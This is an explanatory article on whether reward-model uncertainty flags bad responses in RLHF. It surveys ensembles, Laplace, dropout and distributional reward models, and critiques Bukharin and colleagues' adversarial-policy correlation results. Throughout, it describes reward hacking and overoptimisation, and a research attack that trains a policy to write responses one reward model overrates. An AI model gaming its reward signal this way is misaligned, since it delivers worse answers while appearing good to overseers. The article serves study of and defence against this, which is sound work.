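# Does a reward model's uncertainty reveal bad responses? Why it fails on in-distribution inputs

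## Reward models, their errors and the idea of penalising uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some of the scores are wrong, so many methods estimate how uncertain each score is and lower the reward where the uncertainty is high. This penalty makes sense if responses with highly uncertain scores deserve less reward. That is doubtful for ordinary responses, because *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation close to zero between uncertainty and quality for them.

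RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally train the language model to score well on it. The language model in this last stage is called the policy, and the model it starts from, usually the SFT model, is the reference policy. When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use that check instead of a reward model to reward the policy. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such checks capture only a narrow part of quality. Developers still need a reward model to score helpfulness, safety and tone.

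### From comparisons to scores

People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so the data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human conversations with 21 language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the response from another model, which answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

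To turn such choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that an annotator prefers Ramaphosa. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all pairs. In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if they chose Zuma, in which case training changes the two scores much more.

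Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the formula's result. Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 2.0 means little by itself, and two reward models fitted to the same pairs can give scores at different levels. Comparing scores across models therefore requires rescaling them first. Bukharin and colleagues, for instance, normalise every reward model's scores to mean zero and standard deviation one.

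### Training a policy against the score

The policy's training objective rewards high scores and charges for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, x the prompt and y a response that the policy produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which each response has become more likely. A response that is now ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that is 0.23 units of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the score rises by more than that.

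The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a weight proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The reward error is the score minus the response's real quality, measured on the same scale. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.5 too high. The optimal policy then gives that response e⁵, or about 148, times the weight it would have had with a correct score. Scoring 0.5 too low makes a response nearly disappear, which is a loss if the response was good. Overestimates do more visible harm because the policy ends up producing the overrated responses.

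Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any training. It draws n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.2 for n = 512. A larger n raises the chance of drawing an excellent response, but also of drawing a response whose score is badly inflated.

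### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward set-up

Past some point, further training can keep raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Studying it requires measuring true quality throughout training, and that many human labels would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score throughout.

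The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a reflects the early improvement and b the growing damage, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so beyond the point where length helps. They also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on training settings.

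The set-up has known weaknesses. The gold and weaker models may make correlated errors, which could make the synthetic results a poor guide to training on human preferences. The set-up also ignores any gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

A later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), reports the same rise and fall when quality is measured by whether the answer is correct. In its best-of-n experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a reward model chose among answers from a small Llama model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

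More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If data removes reward errors this slowly, it would be very useful to know which scores to distrust.

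### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty about a preference comes from disagreement between the annotators who label the data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the better response, 33.6% of the labels changed, which gives a sense of how large this uncertainty can be.

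Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a reward model trained on very few legal questions has little basis for scoring legal answers, and training it on more legal comparisons would reduce this uncertainty.

It can be hard to predict which answer an annotator will prefer even when there is little uncertainty about the rewards. If two answers to a very common question are equally good, nobody can predict which one the next annotator will pick, but with enough data the reward model can establish quite precisely that their scores are equal. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes this in terms of the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the random choice of label accounts for all the aleatoric uncertainty. The reward itself is a fixed number, so uncertainty about it is purely epistemic, meaning that it comes only from lack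 of knowledge.

Other methods drop that assumption and model the reward itself as a distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards in proportion to both kinds of uncertainty, on the view that the reward is least trustworthy where both are highest. Because label noise is included, the discount also applies to familiar responses that people disagree about.

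### The case for a penalty

An early statement of the idea comes from DeepMind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested that an agent could defer to a human or make risk-averse decisions when the reward model's uncertainty is large, "for instance on inputs that do not resemble the training distribution". They warned that handling such inputs reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

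The argument applies to language models because a reward model is trained on a limited set of responses and is reliable only near them. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that set, especially those whose scores are too high. The KL penalty slows this movement but does not depend on which scores are wrong. If an estimate of uncertainty rises as responses become unfamiliar, subtracting it from the reward reduces the incentive to produce them. Coste and colleagues make a similar case for training several reward models and penalising their disagreement. When one model gives a poor response a high score and the others do not, the disagreement reveals the error.

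Reinforcement-learning researchers call this approach pessimism. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a standard reward model outputs a single number and no principled measure of uncertainty. The measure therefore has to come from somewhere else. Yu and colleagues require it to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. If it is, the adjusted score should stay at or below the true reward, and close to it for good responses. If the measure varies among typical responses for reasons unrelated to their scores' accuracy, penalising it will change their ranking for no benefit.

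### Familiar to the reward model or to the policy

Strictly, an in-distribution response is one that resembles the reward model's training data, but researchers often use the term to mean a sample from the reference policy. In the standard recipe, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the SFT model generates both responses in every preference pair. The two meanings then coincide, at least for prompts like those in the training data.

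In other setups, the reward model's training responses and the policy's samples need not coincide. Bukharin and colleagues trained their experimental reward models on an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preferences, after relabelling it with a gold model. Their "in-distribution" responses were samples from the SFT policy, which are not the responses in that dataset. Yu and colleagues used ready-made reward models and openly treated the policy's own samples as a proxy for the reward models' training data. The two sets probably overlap a lot in cases like these, since both consist largely of fluent answers to ordinary requests. But the policy may tend towards styles or lengths that the preference data barely cover, and the data may contain answers that the policy would almost never produce. The mismatch also limits the KL penalty, which holds the policy near the reference policy and so keeps its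 responses close to the reward model's training data only as far as the two sets overlap.

### Unfamiliar, wrongly scored, or bad

High uncertainty could indicate that a response is unlike the training data, that its score is wrong, or that the response is bad. People who argue for penalising uncertainty tend to treat these as equivalent, but one can be true without the others.

An unfamiliar response can still be good. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A reward model fitted to people's opinions of ordinary moves might well score it too low, and an uncertainty penalty would lower the score further. Yu and colleagues similarly say that methods that keep best-of-n selection close to the reference policy block better responses slightly outside the usual range.

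A reward model can give the wrong score to a response that resembles its training data. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality. It then scores a padded answer too high, although nothing about the answer, including its length, is unusual. *RewardUQ* classifies such errors as "confident false" predictions, in which the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order and the uncertainty ranges around their scores do not overlap.

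A bad response can also be both familiar and correctly scored. "Jacob Zuma" is a wrong answer of a very common type. A good reward model gives it a low score with little uncertainty, and the low score makes an uncertainty penalty unnecessary.

Bukharin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution responses are likely to be of low quality because they depart from the expert responses in the preference data. This is plausible for garbled text but much less so for an unusual, correct solution. A penalty on uncertainty does not strictly depend on this link, though. Its purpose is to counter inflated scores, and uncertainty could be high where scores are too high even if it is unrelated to quality overall. This has to be tested separately by comparing uncertainty with the reward error.

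## How a reward model's uncertainty is estimated

Most methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty by estimating how much a reward model's score would change under slightly different training, meaning another random seed, other data, or other weights that fit the data about as well. A small change suggests that the training data determine the score. Other methods train the model to output a range of scores, which mostly reflects noise in the labels, or aleatoric uncertainty.

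### Full ensembles

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models on the same task. For a new response, developers run all K models and take the mean and standard deviation of their scores:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

The members of an ensemble must differ in some way. The way that takes the least compute is to change the random seed, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. Developers can also give each member a different random sample of the pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Models that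 share a pretraining run also share what they learned in it, so an ensemble is more diverse when its members come from different runs.

An ensemble of K models takes roughly K times the training, memory and scoring time of one model, so most ensembles have between three and ten members. So few members give an imprecise estimate of the spread. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the variance as √(2/(K−1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Some of the variation in u between responses is therefore sampling noise.

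An ensemble of reward models measures only the epistemic uncertainty that makes its members disagree. If they all overrate padded answers by the same amount, the uncertainty estimate u is zero.

### Offsets that look like disagreement

Some of the disagreement between ensemble members can be meaningless. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a constant C(x) to all its scores for prompt x without changing the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Each ensemble member can end up with its own constants, so members can give a response different scores even when they agree on how it compares with other responses.

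Suppose five models score two responses to one prompt, and the fifth model's offset for that prompt then rises by 3.

| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Model 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Model 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Model 5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.35 | 1.46 | 1.01 |

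After the shift, model 5 still scores A 1.7 above B, so it still gives A a 0.85 probability of winning the comparison. But the standard deviation for A has risen ninefold, and A now looks more uncertain than B. Before the shift, B was the more uncertain response, with good reason, because model 5 scored it much lower than the other models did.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and scored the response pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. For each pair they computed the variance, across the ten models, of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the accepted and rejected scores. Any offset common to both scores cancels in the difference. On reasoning prompts the first variance averaged 4.71 and the second 0.09. If the models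 had disagreed about each response independently, the difference would have had the larger variance, so nearly all the disagreement on those prompts was a shared offset. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models still disagreed a good deal about the gap between the two scores.

The usual fix, from Eisenstein and colleagues, adds a centring term to the training loss for each pair:

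$$-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) \;+\; \gamma\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is a small positive number. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't affect the first part but changes the second, the centring term, which is smallest when the scores sum to zero. In the example, the shift raises the sum of model 5's scores for A and B from 2.7 to 8.7. With γ at 0.01, the centring term rises from 0.07 to 0.76, so training pushes the offset back down.

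*RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says that practitioners often overlook it. The documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used training library, lists the centring term as an option that is off by default. An ensemble of ready-made reward models may therefore have large offsets. Normalising each model's scores over a whole dataset, as Bukharin and colleagues did, subtracts one constant per model, so it cannot remove offsets that vary by prompt. The centring term acts on the training prompts, so it keeps offsets small on new prompts only if its effect generalises.

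Another solution is to measure disagreement about comparisons. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) took the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities that one summary would beat another. Offsets don't affect these probabilities. This method suits choosing which pairs to label, but a penalty on a single response would need a fixed response to compare it with. Reward models trained on numerical ratings don't have the offset problem, because the ratings fix the level of the rewards.

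### Ensembles of heads and adapters

Ensemble members can share most of one network to save computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to label, freezes the weights of a pretrained language model and uses its last hidden layer at the final token as a feature vector z for each prompt and response. Several small neural networks, called heads, each map z to a score. Scoring takes one pass through the large model and negligible computation for the heads. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

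Heads trained on the same pairs tend to converge. For a linear head on fixed features the loss is convex, so enough training would normally bring every head to the same solution and eliminate the spread. *ActiveUltraFeedback* counters this with an anchoring term that penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads still agree on features for which the preference data provide plenty of evidence, because the data outweigh the anchor, but they disagree where evidence is scarce because each head stays near its random start. The anchor's strength decays over successive rounds of labelling.

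This is again epistemic uncertainty, but only about how to turn the features into a score. If the frozen model gives a correct and an incorrect answer nearly the same features, each head scores the two answers nearly equally, so the heads disagree about as much on one as on the other. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues loosened this restriction in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) by fine-tuning the shared network along with three linear heads. The heads still received identical features, but preference data had shaped those features. Their model needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each member of a full ensemble.

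Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. These added matrices often have less than 1% as many parameters as the original model. A LoRA ensemble trains several of these adapters on one base model, so it needs little extra storage. Scoring a response takes a separate pass for each adapter because each one changes the intermediate layers.

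Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. One likely reason is that the B matrix starts at zero, so every adapter begins by leaving the base model unchanged. To make the members differ, they stacked the members' A matrices and added a training term that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size. For a given size, the norm is larger when the members' matrices point in different directions. The term makes the weights differ, but it doesn't ensure that the members disagree on the responses they score wrongly.

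### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, scores the same response K times with a new random subset switched off each time, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. This produces a rough ensemble from a single trained network, and researchers interpret the spread of the scores as approximate epistemic uncertainty.

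The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs directly, and reads an implicit reward from how much more likely the trained model makes a response than the reference policy does:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it also cancels when those responses are compared. The masks apply just before the output layer, so the rest of the network runs once and only the final step repeats for each mask.

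Estimating uncertainty with dropout takes little compute, but the size of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Switching off more units generally moves the score more, even when the data are the same. Masks near the output also leave the earlier layers unchanged, so they can't be used to detect when those layers represent a response badly.

### The Bayesian linear head

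A Bayesian method uses a probability distribution over weights rather than a single best set. This takes a great deal of computation for a full language model but is manageable for one linear head. The reward is r = θᵀz, where z is the frozen feature vector and θ is the head's weights. Before training, θ has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and λ controls its width. Training finds the most probable θ given the preference pairs. The Laplace approximation then replaces the exact distribution of θ given those pairs with a Gaussian around that solution, narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat.

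The matrix H records this curvature. In *RewardUQ*'s simplified version,

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The full formula gives more weight to pairs whose two responses get similar scores from the model. *RewardUQ* leaves those weights out so that H can be updated by addition as new labels arrive.

In an example with two features and λ = 1, the responses in 99 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature only, and those in three other pairs differ by 1 in the second only. H then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with features (1, 0) has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has u = √(1/4) = 0.5. The second response's uncertainty is higher because fewer training pairs differ in its feature.

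This calculation does not use any information about which response is good. Responses with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have opposite scores but the same uncertainty. Reversing every label in the dataset would reverse every score but leave H unchanged, because (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ is the same whichever response comes first. So u depends on the new response's features and on how features varied in the training pairs. It can be related to quality only if poor responses have unusual features more often than good ones do.

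The offset problem also affects u. Suppose a third feature equals 1 for every response to legal questions. It cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so comparisons add nothing to H in that direction, and it contributes 1/λ to u² for every legal answer. In the example, the two uncertainties become 1.00 and 1.12, so a fivefold difference shrinks to 12%. Most of u now comes from uncertainty about the shared reward level of legal answers, which the comparisons never determine. Computing u for the difference between two responses to the same prompt removes this contribution.

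Scoring takes one pass through the model and, as Hahami and colleagues note, a matrix product whose computation grows with the square of the number of features. With 2,048 features, the product takes about 4 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation in the pass itself. The estimated uncertainty is epistemic and relies on the features being adequate, a weakness it shares with frozen-feature ensembles. *RewardUQ* found that none of the methods it compared, which were this head, two kinds of low-compute ensemble and dropout, was consistently best.

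### Laplace approximation over LoRA weights

The same approximation can cover weights throughout the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, first train a reward model with a LoRA adapter in the usual way. They then estimate the curvature at the trained adapter weights and invert it to get a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the weights could move while still fitting the data. For a new response they compute the gradient g, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each adapter weight. The variance of the score is

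$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

For a linear head, the gradient g is z, so the formula reduces to the previous one. With adapters in many layers, g also reflects how the score would change if the network represented the response differently. The method must compute a gradient as well as a forward pass for every score, but it works on an already trained model and doesn't change its scores.

Λ measures epistemic uncertainty, but only for small changes to the weights around one solution. It doesn't account for very different weights that might fit the preferences equally well. An ensemble could find such weights, and Yang and colleagues do combine the two methods. Their formula averages the members' scores and gives that average a variance of ΣΛᵢ/n², which does not include the spread between the scores. Three models that score a response 1, 2 and 9 therefore get the same combined uncertainty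 as three that all score it 4, if their individual variances match.

### Reward models that output a distribution

The remaining methods train one model to predict a spread. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model called URM on ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, URM outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ. Maximum-likelihood training fits both to the observed ratings, so σ grows for kinds of response whose ratings scatter widely around the prediction. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, and the total for a response is the sum of its attribute variances.

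Lou and colleagues also trained URM in a second way, by drawing a score from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and minimising its squared distance from the rating R. This version scored higher on RewardBench, at 92.9 against 91.7. But its loss, averaged over the random draws, is (μ − R)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero however much annotators disagree. This makes the spread less meaningful than in the first version, even though the second is more accurate.

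URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different seeds, estimates epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two of their rewards. It takes three times as much compute as a single URM and, like any other ensemble, measures disagreement between models.

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) learns a spread from preference pairs alone. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give each response a Gaussian reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and average the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' distributions:

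$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int \sigma_{\mathrm{sig}}(t)\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(t \,\middle|\, \mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\right)dt$$

Here σ_sig is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. A wider distribution moves the probability towards one half, which raises the loss when the means are in the right order and lowers it when they are in the wrong order. Training therefore shrinks σ for responses the model ranks correctly and enlarges it for those it ranks incorrectly.

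Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses. They do not use σ directly because, they argue, a spread is large or small only relative to the gaps between means. The overlap measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones. For two responses with means 2 apart, the overlap is 0.14 if both have σ = 0.5 and 0.61 if both have σ = 1.

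The overlap depends on the mean as well as the spread, so a response that scores far above all the others overlaps with almost none of them and is rated highly certain, unless its σ is also large. A response with a badly inflated score can therefore be rated highly certain. During policy training, Sun and colleagues compare each response with the most recent ones, so the overlap rises again once many responses score that highly. Comparing means across prompts also brings back the offset problem.

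PURM needs one pass through the model, while a five-member ensemble needs five. *RewardUQ* classifies models of this kind as aleatoric. The loss supports this classification because it sets σ from how well predictions match the labels on the training pairs. Sun and colleagues say that PURM also detects epistemic uncertainty, citing a test on unfamiliar domains. The loss contains no term for unfamiliar inputs, so any such ability must come from how the network extrapolates.

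Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop the Gaussian assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their model, UARM, outputs quantiles, such as the scores that 10% and 20% of ratings for a response like this should fall below. They train it with the pinball loss, which penalizes guessing too low and guessing too high by different amounts. For the 90% quantile, guessing one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and guessing one point too high adds 0.1, so the best guess is a value that nine ratings in ten fall below. They use the median as the reward.

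A calibration step then sets the width of the interval around the predicted rating. Pan and colleagues hold back 20% of the training data and count, for each held-out response, how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles the interval must span to include the actual rating. They choose the number of gaps that is enough for a target share of these responses, 90% in their experiments. If the model has ten gaps and good quantiles, about nine should be enough, while an overconfident model needs all ten. They then use that number to build an interval for each new response, and the interval's width is their measure of uncertainty.

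The interval's width mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the ratings themselves. A response that everyone would rate 1 out of 5 should therefore get an interval as narrow as one that everyone would rate 5. Scoring a response takes a single pass, but training requires numerical ratings, which preference pairs do not provide. The 90% guarantee holds on average over responses drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable.

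## Testing uncertainty against quality on ordinary and adversarial responses

To test whether a reward model's uncertainty reveals bad responses, Bukharin and colleagues measured the uncertainty and quality of many responses and computed the correlation. They did this once with ordinary responses and once with responses from a policy trained to fool a reward model. This was a short preliminary analysis for a paper mainly about finding responses that a reward model overrates and adding them to its training data.

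### How the experiment worked

Bukharin and colleagues used NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They relabeled the preference pairs in HelpSteer2-Preferences with it, so its scores defined quality throughout. They then trained two smaller reward models on the new labels, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differing only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data. The attack targeted one of these models, whose score is written R₁. The other, with score R₂, served as a comparison.

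The ordinary responses were samples from the reference policy. For the adversarial responses, Bukharin and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. A response counted as a candidate only if the target model scored it above the reference policy's average for that prompt. Candidates then earned the reward

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

with λ set to 8, 10 or 12, and all other responses earned much less. With λ at 10, a response that the target model scores 0.5 and the comparison model −2 earns 20.5. If both models score it 2, it earns −18. The policy therefore learned to write responses that the target model liked somewhat more than usual and the comparison model disliked intensely.

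The Pearson correlation between uncertainty and gold score was −0.05 for the ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversarial ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship explains, so uncertainty accounted for 0.25% of the variation in gold score among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones. If both quantities were normally distributed, guessing that the more uncertain of two random responses is worse would be right 52% of the time for ordinary responses and 75% of the time for adversarial ones.

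Bukharin and colleagues do not give a sample size or confidence interval for these correlations. If each correlation was computed from 128 responses, one per prompt in their attack evaluation, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.22 to 0.12 for ordinary responses and −0.78 to −0.60 for adversarial ones. The two correlations would still clearly differ, and uncertainty would explain at most 5% of the variance in quality among ordinary responses.

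Bukharin and colleagues also checked that the target model gave the two sets similar scores. Its scores therefore could not show that the adversarial responses were worse, so detecting this required the comparison model. If the target model had scored those responses low, their poor quality would have been clear without any estimate of uncertainty.

The sets are matched on R₁ only as wholes, so R₁ still varies within the adversarial set. Because R₁ is part of the uncertainty measure, some of the −0.70 correlation could come from R₁ itself. A partial correlation would separate the effect of R₁ from that of uncertainty by, in effect, comparing responses with equal R₁, but the paper does not include one.

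### Two meanings of one symbol

Bukharin and colleagues correlate uncertainty, U, with the gold score, but they don't say which of two meanings of U they used. They first define U as the standard deviation of the reward models' scores, which for two models is proportional to the gap |R₁ − R₂|. When they introduce the attack, just before reporting the correlations, they reuse U for the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂.

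The two quantities behave very differently, as some invented scores show:

| | R₁ | R₂ | Gap | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models rate the response highly | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Both models rate it poorly | −1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the target model rates it highly | 1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |
| Only the comparison model rates it highly | −1 | 1 | 2 | −11 |

When both models give a response the same low score, the gap is zero but the weighted difference is 9, almost as high as for a response that fools the target model. The weighted difference is mostly the comparison model's score with its sign reversed. It works as an attack objective because the threshold on R₁ excludes responses that both models score low. Without that threshold, it does not measure uncertainty.

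Take the ordinary responses first, and suppose U is the weighted difference. Write ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the correlations of the two models' scores with the gold score, and r for their correlation with each other. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(R_1-\lambda R_2,\; G) = \frac{\rho_1-\lambda\rho_2}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda r}}$$

where G is the gold score. The two models had the same training apart from data order, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ should be nearly equal. With r at 0.8 and λ at 10, the formula gives −0.98 times their common value, and the result hardly changes for λ of 8 or 12. A correlation of −0.05 would then mean that each reward model's score had a correlation of only about 0.05 with the gold score, making both models almost useless on ordinary responses.

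That is hard to believe, because ordinary policy training in the same synthetic set-up reached its best performance after 50 steps, so the reward models must have been improving the policy's responses for a while. With large prompt-specific offsets, a reward model could rank responses to the same prompt well and still show a weak correlation when all prompts are pooled, but the effect would have to be extreme. If the correlation within prompts were 0.6 and differences between prompts were pure noise, those differences would have to account for about 92% of the variance in scores to bring the pooled correlation down to 0.05.

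If U is the gap between the two models' scores, a correlation of −0.05 with quality is unsurprising. The gap is an absolute difference, so it does not record whether the target model or the comparison model scored a response higher. Its correlation with quality is zero if the models disagree about good responses as much as about bad ones. When R₁, R₂ and the gold score are jointly normal and the two models have equal means, the correlation is exactly zero however accurate the models are. The result therefore shows that the models disagreed about as much on good ordinary responses as on bad ones. It does not show that the models were poor or that their disagreement was meaningless.

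The choice matters much less for the adversarial responses. Training made R₁ higher than R₂ on these responses, so the gap is R₁ − R₂. If R₁ were the same for every response, the gap and the weighted difference would both rise only as R₂ fell, and their correlations with quality would both equal R₂'s with the sign reversed. The −0.70 would then mean that R₂ had a correlation of 0.70 with the gold score.

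If R₁ varies, the two meanings give slightly different results. Suppose R₁ varies half as much as R₂ and is unrelated to either R₂ or quality. To produce the −0.70 correlation, R₂ still needs a correlation of 0.70 with the gold score for the weighted difference, but 0.78 for the gap. Either way, the −0.70 largely measures how well the comparison model judges responses designed to fool the target model.

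The notation suggests the weighted difference, which is the more recent definition at that point in the paper. But the gap is more likely to be the intended meaning, because the conclusion is about methods that penalise ensemble disagreement. Subtracting R₁ − 10R₂ from a reward would mostly encourage the policy to get a high score from the comparison model, which those methods don't do. The −0.05 also makes much more sense as a result about the gap.

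The analysis code would settle the question. Bukharin and colleagues promised to release all code and data, but they appear not to have done so publicly by December 2026. They posted the paper on 8 April 2025, revised it three days later, and published a conference version later that year. The last chapter of Bukharin's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment*, is also about the attack.

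### Is high uncertainty enough?

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty indicates poor quality, but that uncertainty is little help in judging which of two low-uncertainty responses is better. They infer that penalising uncertainty directly during policy training is not ideal and "may add some noise to training". High uncertainty can still help to find adversarial examples, which they add to the reward model's training data as rejected responses.

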